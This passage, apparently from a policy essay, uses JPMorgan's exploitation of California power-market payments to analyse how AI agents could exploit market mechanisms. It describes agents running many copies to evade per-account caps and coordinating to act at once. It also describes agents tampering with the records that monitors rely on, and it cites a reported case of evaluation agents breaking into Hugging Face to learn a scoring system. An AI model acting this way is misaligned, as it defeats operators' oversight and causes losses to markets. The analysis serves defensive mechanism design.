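JPMorgan did not wait, but its situation favoured acting at once more than this example does. It could use each strategy for weeks or months before a fix, and it owed about $170 million a year in rent on a group of older California plants, whether they ran or not. However, it did use a small position to prepare for a larger one. It took control of the two Huntington Beach units in 2010 partly to gain experience before four other plants returned to its control in January 2011 and six more in 2012. The first stage of a staged deployment can give users the same kind of practice.

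### Markets with AI agents

JPMorgan's traders learned partly by trial and error. Each day they received a report on which bids had succeeded, and FERC's staff concluded that the traders could soon predict how the market software would respond. In the day-ahead market, an AI agent would get at most one such result a day for each plant, however fast it could think. But CAISO publishes its rules and the details of its payment formulas, so an agent could do much of its searching in a simulation, trying millions of bids before submitting one. It might then begin with a dozen strategies ready instead of finding them over two years, which would increase $k$ in the bound on losses without giving the monitor any warning.

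The operator can use AI to detect and fix exploits faster, but some delays don't depend on computing speed. CAISO had to prove its case to FERC, and in 2012 JPMorgan objected that CAISO had not shown the plants had market power (the ability to demand a high price because buyers have no good alternative). JPMorgan also pointed out that FERC had refused CAISO similar powers in 2009 for lack of evidence. A regulator may therefore have to wait until somebody uses an exploit before it can approve the remedy. The response is also slowed by a rule, quoted in FERC (2012), that CAISO's market monitor must stop its own investigation once it has referred a suspected violation to FERC.

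An agent can defeat a per-account cap by running many copies of itself. With a cap of 1, an agent that controls 1,000 accounts can take 1,000 before the operator reacts. The copies can also spread the gains so that no account looks unusual. CAISO's monitors had an easier task, because in 2012 ten plants received 95 percent of one type of manual order. If those orders had been spread across many plants, the monitors would still have noticed a rise in the total. An operator that expects many copies should therefore cap and monitor total payments as well as payments to each user.

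Copies also make the waiting problem harder. Competing users might race to be first, but copies that share a goal have no reason to. They can all wait until the last stage and then act at the same moment. This breaks the assumption that an exploit works only once, because 50 copies could each take 100 before the operator can respond.

Caps and monitoring also depend on users acting through the mechanism. JPMorgan went somewhat beyond bidding by telling the Midwest operator that a plant had to run for at least 20 hours, when the true figure was four. When CAISO's monitors asked its traders to explain its bids, they did not mention make-whole payments. An AI agent might go further and tamper with the records or software that the monitors rely on. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's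 scoring system worked, according to the research organisation METR. If an agent can change the records that the operator uses to detect harm, a low payment total no longer shows that the loss is small.

Enforcement after the event may also be harder against AI agents. FERC's rule against manipulation covers bids that break no specific market rule, which makes it useful against unforeseen strategies. But FERC must show that somebody acted with the required state of mind. The JPMorgan settlement cites an internal presentation that credited a new strategy with capturing make-whole payments but did not describe the bids. An agent that learned the same bids by trial and error might leave no such record, and its owner might not know why the bids were profitable.

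Existing rules for automated trading include some of what staged release would need. Since 2018, European Union law has required investment firms, before they deploy a trading algorithm, to limit the number and value of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it can use. These rules apply to algorithms in general and aim mainly to prevent disorderly trading. Firms choose their own limits, and an algorithm can stay within them while profiting from a flaw in the market's payment rules. To limit losses from an exploit nobody has found, the market operator would have to set the caps, apply them to all accounts under common control and decide what evidence justifies raising them.
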